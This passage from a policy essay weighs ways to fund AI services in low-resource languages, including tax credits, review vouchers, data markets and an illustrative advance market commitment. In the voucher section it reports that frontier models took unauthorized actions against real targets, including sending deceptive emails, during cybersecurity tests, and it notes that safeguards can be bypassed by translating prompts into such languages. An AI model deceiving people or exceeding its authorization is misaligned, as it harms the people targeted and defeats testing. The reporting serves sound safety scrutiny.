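Exclusive rights may not even pay data creators very well. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI company that buys content from many creators. The company offers less than the content is worth, and creators respond by putting in less effort, but the company saves more money from the lower price than it loses through poorer content. The underpayment is worst for creators whose work is least like everyone else's, which Dai and colleagues call an "originality penalty". They had writers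 and artists in mind, but speakers of an unusual dialect could face the same problem if companies prefer recordings that represent most of their customers.

### A tax credit for language work

A tax credit is easier to apply to AI because it needs neither a regulator nor a separate product. It would help most with improvements that are already close to profitable. In the earlier example of a $2 million improvement that would earn $1 million from a group of 20,000, a 50% credit would let the developer break even. For the group of 2 million users who bring in an extra $40,000 a year, the same credit would shorten the payback period from 50 years to 25, so the company would still reject the project.

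Officials would find it hard to check claims for a similar credit for AI training. The orphan credit covers trials for one designated disease, whereas AI companies train on many languages at once. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing, roughly what Anthropic now spends, could attribute a thousandth of that to neglected languages. With a 25% credit, it would receive $2.5 million without changing how it trains its models.

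The credit can be expensive even when companies claim it honestly. If a company already spends $10 million a year on such languages and the credit leads it to spend $11 million, the government pays $2.75 million for $1 million of extra work. A credit that covered only increases over the previous year would cost $250,000, but the company could still report a false increase by relabeling ordinary spending.

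A tax credit would work better if it covered only payments to people outside the company for recording speech in listed languages, rating answers or testing models. Officials could check these payments against invoices and ask the speakers whether they did the work. Nonprofits such as Jacaranda Health usually owe no tax, so they would benefit only if the government paid the credit in cash, which would make it much like a grant.

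### Selling a faster review

A priority review voucher works only if companies face a queue they would pay to shorten. The closest thing to such a queue in AI comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Officials assess models' hacking abilities against a classified threshold. A developer whose model crosses it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorize any licensing requirement.

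Companies are therefore formally free to skip the wait, but they may be afraid to. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch 12 days after that. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy work at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the program is voluntary in name only.

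Companies seem to value a shorter review. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. Suppose a new model would add $5 million a day in profit until its successor replaces it. Cutting the review from 30 days to 14 would be worth $80 million, which is within the range of past drug voucher prices.

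But a company would struggle to price such a voucher. The government agreed a framework with leading companies in August and has not published it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that decide which models the framework covers. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown. Few companies would bid, since the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Officials can also clear a model early for free, and a company that expects this won't pay for a voucher.

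The public could lose a lot from such a trade. A drug voucher doesn't change the standard of evidence, but the 30-day period for AI limits the government's access to the model, so a shorter review would probably mean less testing. Nolan also reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had switched off some safeguards for these tests, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved on to real targets.

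Suppose a missed flaw would cause $10 billion of damage. If 16 fewer days of testing raised the chance of missing one by more than 0.8 percentage points, the added expected damage would exceed the voucher's $80 million value. Speakers of low-resource languages could be among those harmed. Schlaepfer (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, notes that people can get around a model's safeguards by machine-translating prompts into these languages, and he wants governments to add language-specific checks to testing before release. A company that earned a voucher by serving Yoruba speakers could leave officials less time to check whether its next model was safe in Yoruba.

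Offering companies a higher place in a queue for something other than scrutiny would avoid this problem. Data centers in many places wait years for a connection to the electricity grid, and AI companies would pay a lot to wait less. But moving one data center up the queue would delay other customers, such as factories and new housing, and their losses wouldn't appear in any budget.

### A market in local data

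An advance market commitment doesn't need a regulator or a queue. The Center for Global Development cites the pneumococcal pilot as a precedent in its 2026 proposal for a market in local data. A central fund would reward people and organizations for contributing language data, which AI developers would then share. The proposal has four components: validation, payment, privacy and feedback.

Local people would validate contributions, because developers in Silicon Valley can't tell whether a Congolese farmer would understand a sentence. Contributors might agree to approve each other's bad recordings, so several reviewers from similar but distant communities would check each one. Suppose one reviewer in ten is corrupt. If the fund picks three at random and requires all of them to approve, the chance that all three are corrupt and could pass a worthless recording is one in a thousand.

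Contributors would be paid according to how much their data helps people use services. For example, a contributor might earn more if their recordings led thousands of people to use a health line. To protect privacy, the Center suggests software that removes sensitive details from text, or that separates what people say from the sound of their voices, since a voice alone can identify someone.

With feedback as the incentive, developers that received data would return information about how people used their services, including how they phrased their questions, and this would improve the next models. Dai and colleagues' model suggests a limit to this feedback. In it, people rely more on AI when it is good, their writing becomes more alike, and training on that writing makes the AI worse. Similarly, if people had learned to phrase questions in ways that work well with a chatbot, their questions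 would provide little information about how they normally talk.

The Center acknowledges that its design is incomplete, and the payment rule is the largest gap. A developer may mix one person's recordings with millions of others and build several services on the result, so nobody can easily tell which recordings helped. The proposal also doesn't settle how large the fund should be, or what would make AI companies use the data once they had it.

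Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain with the AI company on behalf of all creators and divide the money according to each one's contribution. In their model, this pays the most original creators properly. But the result assumes full information, including how much each contribution is worth, which the Center doesn't yet know how to measure.

### Tracing who contributed

Data attribution, the obvious way to measure contributions, estimates how strongly each training passage influenced a given answer. Roughly, the software calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to predict the passage better, does the same for the answer, and compares the two changes. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp et al., November 2026) showed that a company can use ordinary training steps to reduce attribution-based payments.

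Researchers trained NanoGPT, a very small language model, on 20 popular books. They treated five of the books as free to use and the other 15 as the property of authors who should be paid, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. At each point they checked in the model's output, they assigned equal payments to the 1,000 most influential training examples. At first the authors received 72% of the money.

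Keating and colleagues then trained the model further on the authors' books. Payments to the authors fell by 9.1% under one attribution method, TRAK, and by 6.9% under another, LoGra. The researchers' explanation is that a passage the model has already learned well gets a low score because the model hardly has to change to predict it. When they also trained the model to forget the free books, those books' scores rose, and payments to the authors fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra.

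The model still wrote like the authors. An AI judge matched its output to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But with this version of the method, the model correctly predicted the next token in unseen passages from the authors' books only 48% of the time, down from 68%. A company would hesitate to accept such a loss in a commercial product. A milder version reduced payments under TRAK by 35.8% and lowered next-token accuracy to 58%. The experiment is tiny, and the effect on a commercial model could be much smaller or larger.

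In the Center's market, a central fund would pay contributors, so AI companies would gain nothing by reducing the payments. But a company that trained hard on Hausa recordings, as donors hoped, might unintentionally lower the Hausa contributors' scores, and more of the money would go to people whose recordings the model had barely learned from. Until researchers solve this measurement problem, a fund would do better to pay a fixed price for each recording that passes review, or to pay for services that people use.

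### An illustrative commitment for a voice health service

This example of an AMC uses invented figures. A donor wants a telephone service that answers health questions aloud, in a language with 2 million potential users. As in the earlier break-even example, the fixed cost is $2 million and each user gains $3 a year. The donor promises to pay $1 per verified user-year, up to a total of $2.5 million. A user-year is one person's use, for one year, of a service that meets the standard.

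If half the group uses the service, the developer earns $1 million a year. It recovers its $2 million fixed cost after two years and reaches the $2.5 million limit after two and a half. A developer interested only in profit will try to build the product if its chance of success is above 80%, since 80% of $2.5 million is $2 million. If answering calls costs 10 cents per user per year, the required chance rises to 89%. An AMC of this size would therefore attract only developers whose product was nearly ready.

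The binding promise would address the same hold-up problem for AI as it does for vaccines. Without it, a health ministry could wait until the service existed and then offer only the 10 cents per user that the service costs to run. The rule that tied each vaccine maker's share of the fund to the supply it promised is less necessary for AI, because a developer can usually rent more computing power at short notice.

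Now suppose there is an even chance that the service would have arrived without the AMC. For every two services the donor pays for, at a total of $5 million, only one exists because of the donor. Each success that the AMC actually caused therefore costs $5 million. In general:

cost per success caused = payment per success / (1 − chance of arriving unaided)

| Chance of arriving unaided | Cost per success caused |
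|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $3.1 million |
| 50% | $5 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |

The donor pays $2.5 million for 2.5 million user-years, which are worth $7.5 million to users. The AMC is good value if there is a 50% chance that the service would have arrived without it, and poor value if that chance is 80%. The break-even point is about 67%. Often the service would have arrived anyway, but later. If the AMC brings it forward by one year, the donor pays $2.5 million to give a million people a year of use worth $3 million in total, which is only just worthwhile.

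The donor can improve these odds by testing existing products before making the promise. If a general chatbot already meets or nearly meets the standard, the donor should spend the money elsewhere.

### Writing the contract

The donor has to define the group carefully, because a payment per user gives the developer a reason to favor the people who are easiest to serve. In this example, payments for 1.25 million people in towns could use up the whole fund in two years while everyone else got a service that barely understood them. The Center for Global Development points out that recordings of young urban men only partly help a system understand an elderly rural woman on a bad phone line. Swahili also differs between inland Congo and the Kenyan coast, and a Rwandan mother may speak Kinyarwanda but use French words when talking about health. The donor could set a minimum standard for each subgroup,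 but each would then need its own testers.

The standard should test whether the service is useful. Meta claims that its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages, but the Center reports that technical claims like this have not led to reliable service in local communities. Nurses who speak the language could listen to a sample of calls, with the callers' consent, and judge whether the advice was correct and whether the caller could follow it with the medicines available nearby. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* notes that existing software is often better than having no doctor at all, so a pass mark suited to a well-staffed hospital could keep out a service that would help. Requiring a small payment from the health ministry would add another check, as it does in an AMC for vaccines.

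Verifying use is harder than counting vials of vaccine. The call records come from the developer, which earns $1 for each user it reports, and AI voices can make fake calls convincing. If someone counts as a user after four calls and a fake call costs 5 cents, a dishonest developer can spend 20 cents to earn $1. An auditor could phone 400 reported users at random. If 20% were fake, the auditor would know the share among all reported users to within about four percentage points, and the donor could reduce the payment or cancel the contract. But some real users won't answer, and others won't want a stranger to know that they called about HIV.

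For a general chatbot, the company's own statistics might help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish reports on how people use their products, and the Center for Global Development describes these reports as remarkably detailed. However, a company would be reporting the figures that determined its own reward, so the donor would still need an independent audit.

A service may change after it passes the test. The provider may retire the underlying model, or an update may make the service worse in one language, so the donor would have to repeat the test after every major change. The standard can also become outdated. Donors took three years to get from the pneumococcal pledge to the first supply contracts. By contrast, the Yoruba scores of Anthropic's weakest models rose sharply in little more than one year, although the test changed too. Paying by the user-year offers some protection, since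 payments stop when people move to something better, but a developer that foresees this will want a higher price.

### Compared with a plain grant for data

A donor with $2.5 million could instead pay for data in two languages, since Brey's figures in Cheney imply an estimate of $1.25 million per language. Suppose that open data in one language raises the chance of a good health service from 50% to 75%. Four of these grants would then produce one additional service on average, at a cost of $5 million, the same as with the AMC. The cost per additional service falls to about $3.1 million if the data raises the chance to 90%, and rises to $12.5 million if it raises the chance only to 60%. A grant is therefore the better choice if developers mainly lack data, but a poor one if they have some other reason not to build the service.

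A grant has advantages that this calculation leaves out. Applicants to Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call* had to commit to fully open-licensed datasets, which any number of developers can use for health, farming or anything else. A developer working towards an AMC has a reason to keep its recordings secret. If it published them and a rival used them to win half the users, its income would fall from $2.5 million to $1.25 million, which is less than the cost of building the service. Developers can also use recordings to train later models, whereas a service built on this year's model may soon be out of date.

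Open licenses don't suit everyone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, restricts its language recordings to uses that benefit Māori. Donors could accept such terms, but fewer companies would then use the data.

Rethink Priorities found that AI projects in poorer countries mostly meet obstacles at two stages. Developers often lack local data when they design a product, and users often can't pay enough to keep it running on a large scale. A donor could therefore use a data grant to help with the design and an AMC to help with the running costs. If $1.25 million of the $2 million fixed cost is for data, a grant could cover that part and leave the developer to spend $750,000. An AMC of about $940,000 would then be enough to attract a developer with an 80% chance of success.

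Allowing for failures, the donor would spend an average of $2 million with either approach. But with the grant, everyone could use the recordings, and a local developer would risk $750,000 instead of $2 million. The donor would carry more of the risk, since it would pay for the data even if no service followed.

For a language such as Fongbe, which commercial models from 2024 and 2025 translated very badly, the grant should come first because the main obstacle is the lack of recordings. Models already translate Hausa well, so the main obstacle there may be the cost of serving people who can't pay, and a small AMC makes more sense.
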